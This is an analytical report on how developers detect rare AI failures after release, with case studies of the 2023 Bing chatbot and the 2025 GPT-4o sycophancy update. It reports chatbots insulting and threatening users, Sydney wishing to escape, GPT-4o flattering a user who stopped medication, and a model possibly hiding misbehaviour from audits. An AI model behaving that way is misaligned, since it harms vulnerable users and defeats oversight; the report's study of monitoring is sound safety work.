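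Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real deployments can be millions of times larger than the test. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of prompt as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model adapt to its refusals, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

Even rewording a question can greatly change how likely a model is to respond harmfully. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes less than once in a million attempts. For one rewording of the same question, the estimate was 19%. The public will supply a huge number of wordings without testers having to invent them.

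To estimate such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal workings so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on small models and single questions.

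*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods for estimating the rates of still rarer failures, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, in very small models. Some of the methods that search for prompts that trigger the failure often found none and estimated the rate as zero. Others tended to overestimate it. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer an overestimate, even though it would cause more false alarms.

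All of these methods require the researcher to define the failure first. Jones and colleagues, for instance, checked whether answers about chlorine gas contained the word "bleach". A developer can use such a method to forecast how often its chatbot will explain how to make the gas, but won't learn that the chatbot tells people to double their medicine after a missed dose unless someone thinks to ask about that.

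### What each channel picks up

Developers can learn from an unforeseen failure only if someone or something spots it among users' conversations with the model. The most direct way is for a user to complain in the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in long conversations, later user messages frequently contain negative feedback, while praise is rare.

Users don't complain about many failures, though. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure, often a confident wrong answer or one that missed what the user wanted. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those cases, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. The 79% figure somewhat overstates how often users stay silent, because most of the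 conversations had only one user message, so the user never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, the figure was 50%.

Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts. Potts and Sudhof report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no real users saw the new answers, so the finding is weak evidence about how people would react.

Ratings are easier to count than complaints, but users seldom give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At that rate, a fault that occurs ten times a day would get one rating about every 17 days, with no explanation of what went wrong.

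Users may rate bad answers more often than good ones, but a serious fault will not necessarily attract more ratings. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes a user study in which participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for unhelpful answers. When they imagined getting a potentially harmful answer, some saw the buttons as just a vote and looked for a way to report the problem instead. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself, which helps only if the company can find such messages.

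A/B tests compare users of a new version with users of the old one. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests can reveal a small change that affects everyone but that no individual user would notice. They are nearly useless for finding rare faults, since a failure in one of every 100,000 conversations changes an average rating by at most 0.001 percentage points. Averages can also mislead. Users in a small trial liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew because it flattered users.

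Automated classifiers can check far more conversations than people can, and they are good at counting known problems. But when a problem is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. If a classifier checks 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and a fault that occurs ten times a day would be hard to find among them. Developers also have to decide what to look for. OpenAI first designed its monitoring of GPT-3 around the misuse it expected, but people misused the model in many other ways.

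A developer can instead ask a model to look for anything unusual in real use. Williams and colleagues ran such an audit on about 700,000 samples of real GPT-5.4 use and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types. On those assumptions, they could rule out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000. At 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur nearly 2,900 times a day. The audit could miss such a fault because it covered only part of the available data. It would also struggle to catch a model that deliberately hid what it was doing.

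Staff can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. Before launching each new model, OpenAI asks experienced model designers to talk freely with it, which it calls "vibe checks". The designers can judge whether an answer is appropriate as well as correct, but they can try only a small share of the conversations that users will have. If 50 people each hold 100 conversations and find nothing, they can rule out only faults that occur in more than about 1 in 1,700 conversations, and only for the kinds of conversation they had. Their impressions are also hard to weigh against favourable numbers from thousands of users.

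Outside researchers can look for problems that the company has not considered and publish what they find. But they rarely have access to private conversations, so they may be able to show that a fault exists without knowing how common it is. Public collections of conversations, such as WildChat, help to some extent. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat prompts to estimate how often newer OpenAI models would misbehave in real use, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used the company's recent private conversations.

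### How many failures happen before anyone hears of one

Public use can expose a fault before the fault does serious harm only if it occurs often enough, someone recognises it, and they report it to a person who can act on it.

When few users report a fault, it can injure several people before the company learns of it. Suppose that one in ten users affected by the fault that occurs ten times a day recognises it, and one in 100 of those sends a report that someone at the company reads. The company then learns of one occurrence in 1,000, so the first report arrives after 100 days on average. If one occurrence in 200 injures somebody, about five people will have been hurt by then.

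Doubling the number of users would cut the wait to 50 days, but the fault would still occur about 1,000 times before the first report, and it would harm more people each day while the company worked on a repair. Better recognition and reporting of faults would reduce both the delay and the harm. The case for learning from public use therefore also supports spending money on monitoring.

The same arithmetic applies after a repair. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30 million conversations without the fault to be 95% confident that it has become rarer than one in 10 million. At 100 million conversations a day, that takes about seven hours if the company detects every occurrence. If it hears about only one in 1,000, it needs 300 days without a report, so a month without one is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

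Even when a type of failure is common and well reported, the reports come too late if the first case is catastrophic. Jones and colleagues developed their forecasts partly so that developers could act before a dangerous behaviour appeared in use.

### Slow harms and faults that users enjoy

If a chatbot insults its users or answers them in the wrong language, nearly everyone affected will notice. Programmers can often recognise subtler faults by running the code, and Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were especially associated with software development. Users find it much harder to recognise a chatbot's effect on their own judgement.

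In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs about reality, which they found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at one in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 cases daily.

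They also found cases where the harm seemed to have happened. In about 50, users had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had apparently ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. Some thanked Claude with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". In about 50 others, users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. A company that waited for complaints would be much more likely to hear about the messages than about the beliefs.

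Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer judging by ratings alone would count these conversations as successes, and one that used ratings as a reward signal could train its next model to produce more of them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion.

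The study mostly measured potential rather than actual harm, and someone who asks a chatbot to write a difficult message may be happy with the result. But the study may have missed some of the slowest harms, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. If someone gradually withdrew from friends over six months, each conversation might look harmless on its own.

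It is also hard to tell whether a new model has made such a problem worse. In the feedback data, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But different people may have begun to send feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

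## The 2023 Bing chatbot: a quick limit on long conversations

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Over the next few days it insulted some of them and told others it loved them, and on February 17 Microsoft limited every conversation to five exchanges. Microsoft had detected, diagnosed and fixed the problem within ten days of release. But a user in India had reported much the same behaviour eleven weeks before the launch, and nobody who could have acted on the report seems to have read it.

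### What Microsoft tested before launch

The chatbot ran on GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI released that model under its own name. In March, Yusuf Mehdi told Bing's users in *Confirmed* that they had been trying a version of GPT-4 customised for search. OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft the previous summer, according to *Building the New Bing*, a post by Jordi Ribas, who ran Microsoft's search engineering.

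When a user typed a question, Bing searched the web and gave the model the question, the recent conversation, the top search results and Microsoft's system prompt. The recent conversation included the model's own earlier replies, so a strange reply became part of the input for the next one.

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), testers from Microsoft and OpenAI began in late summer 2022 by trying to draw harmful replies from GPT-4 without added safeguards. Experts then attacked the Bing chatbot itself in many rounds, while other testers used it without hostile intent and looked for faults. Microsoft also automated some of the testing. Staff wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results.

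Microsoft lists attempts to bypass the chatbot's rules, harmful content, and statements that the search results did not support as examples of what it measured. None of these tracks how the chatbot's manner changes as a conversation goes on. The document dates from April 2023, so Microsoft may have added some of these tests after the trouble in February.

### The complaint from India

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted some of its replies on Microsoft's support forum (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes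 another reply from the same thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

A second user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, Semafor reported. The customer service representative who answered the thread was not sure it was about Bing. After the February launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said that a year of trials in several countries had produced "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed some complaints. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that nobody escalated the thread because it was so hard to understand.

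Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were genuine, but their date is good evidence that they were. Gupta posted them a week before ChatGPT came out and more than two months before newspapers described anything similar. But one thread is not enough to show how common the fault was in India.

Accounts also differ on which model Gupta was talking to. Microsoft said in 2023 that Sydney was "based on earlier models". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian trial used an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran the trial without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body whose job was to review new models for major risks before release. By this account, the board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then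 did nothing to stop the wider launch.

A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the trials in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the joint board had approved the GPT-4 version released in early 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*. An independent member of OpenAI's own board reportedly heard about the testing from an employee. Microsoft has said that the two companies set up their joint review process in 2021 and applied it to GPT-4, which leaves open whether the review came before or after any trial in India.

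Both possibilities reflect badly on Microsoft. If Gupta was using GPT-4, a small trial had exposed the fault in the model Microsoft was about to release, but the report went unread on a public forum. If it was an older model, two different models showed the same kind of behaviour, and Microsoft did not apply the lesson from the first to the second. The company did say that insights from India had "helped to inform" its work on the new Bing, but it did not say what they were.

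### The replies of February 2023

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with Roose, and that he was "not happily married". The newspaper put the story on its front page. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) describes another user who asked several questions and then mentioned being a journalist, after which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry". Allyn reported for NPR that Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press found the chatbot impressive at first and then hostile.

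Reporters and social media users noticed most of the problems. Willison's collection of the strangest replies drew more than a million visitors. User ratings showed little sign of trouble, with a thumbs-up making up 71% of those on the AI-written answers. Most people were asking ordinary search questions and getting useful replies, and their ratings far outnumbered those of the few who had bad conversations with the chatbot.

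### Microsoft's diagnosis

After seven days of testing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone in which people wrote to it. The company thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

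Parakhin gave Willison a more specific account, published in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023). In his account, after a user writes rude or strange things for several turns, the model mixes up which side wrote which message and begins to write the user's next line instead of its own answer. This makes sense because pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a transcript of a quarrel could plausibly continue with another insult from either side. If the model continues the user's part, the insults appear under Bing's name and become part of the transcript, which makes further insults more likely.

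Long sessions do not explain all of the chatbot's failures. In one conversation that Willison reproduced, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it would be released in December 2022, then confirmed that the date was February 12, 2023. Bing made this factual mistake and contradicted itself within about three user messages, though its replies were not yet hostile.

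Willison (2023), *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, relays a different explanation from the writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen, who had no inside knowledge, speculated that Microsoft had licensed a powerful model without the post-training on human feedback that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. If so, the model had never properly learned to behave like an assistant, and long conversations merely made this more likely to show. Shorter conversations would deal with the confusion that Parakhin described, but a model with too little post-training would need more of it.

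### The cap and its gradual removal

On February 17, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. In a second post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

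Microsoft also added filters that cut off talk about the chatbot's feelings or opinions. Users who asked about Sydney got a polite refusal to continue.

Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began to relax the cap within a week. It announced the first increase in a post, *The new Bing and Edge*, and promised that longer chats would return. Digital Trends (2023) and Neowin (2023) reported the increases up to mid-March, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covered the one in June.

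| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft raised the limit to 15 turns in less than four weeks, which was the length at which it had first found problems. By June the limit was 30 turns.

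Microsoft had changed other things in the meantime. Parakhin said that a new system prompt, "Prompt v96", had to be in place before conversations could get longer. Microsoft also introduced a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. This was aimed at the confusion Parakhin had described. Users could now choose between precise, balanced and creative replies, and a counter showed how many turns they had left. Microsoft also reported adjusting some behaviour that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial", but did not explain how.

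### How good a repair was it?

The cap was a sensible emergency measure because Microsoft could apply it to everyone at once without fully understanding the fault, and most people lost little. But it did not change the model's weights.

How well a cap on conversation length works depends on whether long conversations cause the hostile replies. Suppose hostile replies occur only after the fifteenth turn, and each later turn has a 1% chance of producing one. A single conversation of 50 turns then has 35 risky turns and about a 30% chance of at least one hostile reply (1 − 0.99^35), whereas ten conversations of five turns have no risk. Now suppose instead that every turn has a 0.1% chance. The risk over 50 turns is then about 5% however the user divides them up, so the limit per conversation achieves nothing and only the daily limit helps.

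Microsoft presumably had the data to tell these cases apart, since it could have counted bad replies at each turn. Its posts don't include such a count, or the rate of hostile replies before and after any of the changes. The later increases are some evidence that the other repairs worked, because Microsoft is unlikely to have allowed chats twice as long as those it first identified as risky if the chatbot was still sending hostile replies, especially so soon after front-page coverage. Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" when announcing the increase to 10 turns. But users were also pressing Microsoft for longer chats, so the increases don't prove that longer chats were safe.

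Judging by Microsoft's account, the repair also did little for later models. Two months after the incident, *The new Bing* listed the turn limit as the measure against what it called "conversational drift" and said that the company was still evaluating other approaches. It mentioned no new training, and the prompt and the tags were part of Bing rather than GPT-4. GPT-4 was already finished by then, so any lesson for training would have had to wait for an update or a successor. However, Al-Sibai reported in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* that Microsoft had told Futurism it was working on more advanced models that would incorporate what it had learned.

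### Could Microsoft have found it in the lab?

Microsoft executives cited the episode to argue for public testing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Ribas wrote that the company had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months of lab work. In the post announcing the increase to six turns, Microsoft made the more modest claim that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions.

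The modest claim is believable because people testing a search engine ask it to search for things, and few employees would spend two hours discussing its feelings with it. Microsoft admitted it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment", which users began to do almost immediately.

Scott's claim is much harder to accept. Microsoft told Prakash that 90% of Bing's conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If a message means a user's question, about one conversation in ten was long enough for the trouble Microsoft described. If questions and replies both count as messages, 15 questions make about 30 messages, and the share was between 1% and 10%. Either way, a thousand ordinary conversations would have included at least ten long ones, so long conversations were not very rare, though most of them presumably went fine.

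Testers could also have provoked the chatbot deliberately. If 1 in 20 long, rude conversations produced a hostile reply, a hundred such conversations would have had a 99% chance of revealing the fault. Microsoft had a program that could play the user by April 2023 at the latest, but it had not thought of using this method at first. Parakhin described it as one "we missed initially".

Microsoft had reasons to anticipate the problem. In 2016 it had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, in less than a day, after Twitter users got it to produce racist abuse. Semafor's reporter found it bewildering that Microsoft had missed such obvious flaws. He argued that executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them. Gupta's thread was a more specific warning than Tay because it described the pattern of insults and grandiosity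 that Bing later showed.

The thread supports part of Microsoft's argument, because people using the chatbot revealed something that the laboratory had not. But a little-known trial was enough to reveal it, so Microsoft could have learned of it by reading the complaints from that trial, without launching in 169 countries. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* objected to the whole approach, contrasting it with keeping products in the lab until they are fully tested and safe. That standard may be unattainable for a chatbot, but Microsoft did not meet even the far lower standard of reading the feedback from an existing trial before expanding it.

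### Long conversations again in 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI described another problem with long conversations, in ChatGPT, in response to cases of people using the chatbot during acute crises. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages.

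This seemed almost the opposite of Bing's fault. Bing had turned against its users, who noticed immediately and posted screenshots, whereas ChatGPT could become too compliant with people in distress, who might well not complain. The potential harm was also far greater. The two faults may still be related, because in both cases the model drifted from the behaviour its developers wanted and followed the direction of the conversation instead. Microsoft had already observed that its model picked up the user's tone. But OpenAI did not explain why the training degraded, and no published evidence shows that the mechanism was the same.

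Developers could have concluded from the Bing incident in February 2023 that a model's behaviour at the first turn is poor evidence about its behaviour at the thirtieth. A developer who took that seriously would have repeated its existing safety tests, including those on self-harm, at the end of long conversations, and would have had a good chance of exposing the later problem. If Microsoft and OpenAI had concluded only that chatbots can become rude in long arguments, they would have tested for rudeness and found nothing wrong.

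OpenAI eventually did something like this in October 2025, 32 months after the Bing launch. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced a new test set of long, difficult conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

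So the 2025 failure was a different fault, but it showed that the companies had not fully absorbed the general lesson of 2023. OpenAI may have run some long-conversation tests earlier, since it wrote that it had learned about the weakness "over time", but any such tests were evidently not enough to prevent the failure. The lesson may not have fully carried over partly because Microsoft had encountered the problem in its own product and responded by limiting that product, whereas ChatGPT's safety depended on how OpenAI trained and tested its own models.

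OpenAI also could not simply have copied Microsoft's cap, because people use ChatGPT for long pieces of work, and cutting off someone in a crisis after five turns could itself do harm. It chose gentler measures at first. It began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, and in September 2025 its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

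By May 2026, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise danger that emerges gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It did not give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

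The same update addressed cases where a person shows signs of distress in one conversation and makes a risky request in another. A separate model now writes short notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later conversations. In 2023, Microsoft had made Bing safer by clearing each conversation after five turns. For a person at risk of suicide, that would have erased the messages that showed why the next request was dangerous.

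## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and what followed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. The company then explained the cause in unusual detail and trained its next model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic (less prone to flatter or agree with people at the expense of truth or their interests). This makes the episode one of the better documented cases of carry-over. But the update was the most obvious sign of a wider problem with how ChatGPT treated vulnerable people, and OpenAI took months to recognise that problem.

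### Several improvements that went wrong together

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, published on May 2, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

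OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favor flattery.

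Testing changes separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose the candid answer leads by five points and each of three changes cuts that lead by two. The candid answer still leads after any one or two of them, but loses after all three.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

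Ratings are also unlikely to be the whole explanation for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training and, as its title suggests, disputes blaming it on preference data. OpenAI's account partly fits this. A reward signal can hold sycophancy in check only if the model already has some tendency towards it, so removing the ratings would have returned GPT-4o to its earlier level of sycophancy rather than to zero.

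### The checks before launch

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then tried these versions on some of its users. The clear winner was one that staff called HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

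| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users | No reported obstacle to launch |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Positive |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings by flattering people will look better in a test that counts those ratings. Choosing the most popular of several candidates adds to the effect, since the most flattering one has an advantage.

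The safety evaluations had a different gap, because the ones that could block a launch mostly covered people who wanted help causing harm. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. A model can also fail users who mean no harm and may not even have asked a question, for example by encouraging someone who says they have stopped taking their medication.

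OpenAI's experts came closest to catching the fault. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If they are right, OpenAI's leaders had a specific description of the fault before launch.

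OpenAI decided to launch anyway because the users who had tried the update liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI could have found the fault without a public release. It had already written in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made either part of its launch process. The episode is therefore weak evidence that developers need public use to discover such faults, though it is good evidence that public complaints can force a company to act on a warning it has already received.

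### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users began complaining almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more worrying examples from users' reports. After one user mentioned stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

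OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

User feedback therefore helped cause the fault and also exposed it. A rating records whether someone liked one answer. A person who receives a compliment may enjoy it, and has no way of knowing that ChatGPT is giving everyone the same compliment. The complaints that exposed the fault came from people who noticed the pattern, tried absurd requests and posted the results where others could compare them.

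The flattery was also ridiculous enough to be easy to notice. A model that praised mediocre business plans slightly too much might have earned the same good ratings without giving users any screenshots worth sharing. So OpenAI's fast reaction in April is poor evidence of how quickly it would notice a subtler version of the same fault.

The rollback did not end the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned users to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had complained on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT annoying and too eager to flatter. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Publicly, it said GG had "more balanced" behaviour, which was true compared with HH.

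### Sycophancy tests for GPT-5

Of OpenAI's promises, the easiest for outsiders to check was that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. In July 2025, Georgetown Law wrote that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. OpenAI published the first results from such tests the following month, when it released GPT-5.

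OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company changed its training of GPT-5 in direct response to the April incident. OpenAI admitted that changing a system prompt has less effect on a model's answers than changing its post-training. It took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the GPT-5 reasoning model scored 0.040 (72% lower). OpenAI was still using this version of GPT-4o, which was not the withdrawn April update, so the improvement went beyond undoing April's mistake.

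OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests with real users. In a random sample of responses, it was 69% less common for free users of the faster GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so for free users sycophancy might have fallen from 2% to about 0.6%, or from 0.2% to about 0.06%. Measuring it corrected an important weakness in the company's process. The A/B test in April showed whether people liked the answers, but by August OpenAI was also checking the answers for flattery.

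OpenAI used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5 and did not say whether it used a different grader for the tests. If it used the same grader for both, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever that grader marks as sycophantic.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raised a related objection in a post on the system card. Training against flattery that people notice may teach a model to flatter them in ways they don't notice, which would be more dangerous. Mowshowitz still considered less blatant flattery a large short-term improvement. In a later post, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz wrote that sycophancy in the faster model "still isn't great".

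Some outside tests supported OpenAI's claim of progress in a related area. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to the condition. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found it significantly better in simulated crises, although it still faltered when people talked about feeling addicted to chatbots. These results were evidence that GPT-5 responded better to the people whom flattery could harm most, though neither test measured flattery itself.

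### Later models and independent measurements

OpenAI's later system cards make it hard to tell whether the improvement lasted. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. It covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, which overlap with sycophancy, but a model could do well on all three and still praise a hopeless business plan.

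In these tests, a simulated user holds a long, deliberately difficult conversation with the model, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its safety rules. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. On self-harm, the score fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

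OpenAI launched the model anyway because it saw no increase in bad responses on these subjects in its trial with real users. This is uncomfortably similar to April 2025, when OpenAI gave encouraging results from live users more weight than a warning from another test. Unlike the 2025 user test, the 2026 trial looked for harmful responses instead of relying on what people liked. OpenAI also published the conflicting results and said it would investigate why they differed.

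Still, a live trial can easily miss a change in something so rare. At the rate of self-harm violations that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, a trial of 10,000 replies would contain 0.37 violations on average, or about 1.1 if the rate tripled. To be confident that nothing had changed, OpenAI would need a much larger trial or one that focused on conversations about self-harm. It did not give the size of its trial alongside the result.

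OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next generation improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in conversational safety, hallucination and alignment, but its sections on these subjects give no sycophancy score to compare with GPT-5's 0.052. They include a test based on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and Astra was significantly less likely to repeat the error. This is a safer way to use feedback than rewarding a model for approval, because OpenAI uses complaints only to find possible errors, and a separate grader with web access can check the facts.

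Independent measurements cover more companies but don't settle how much OpenAI improved. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones as of September 2026. Each model received 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 tasks, with the user leaning a different way in each. The study found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Together, these two OpenAI models thus compared rather badly with the rest of the field, but the average doesn't show any difference between them.

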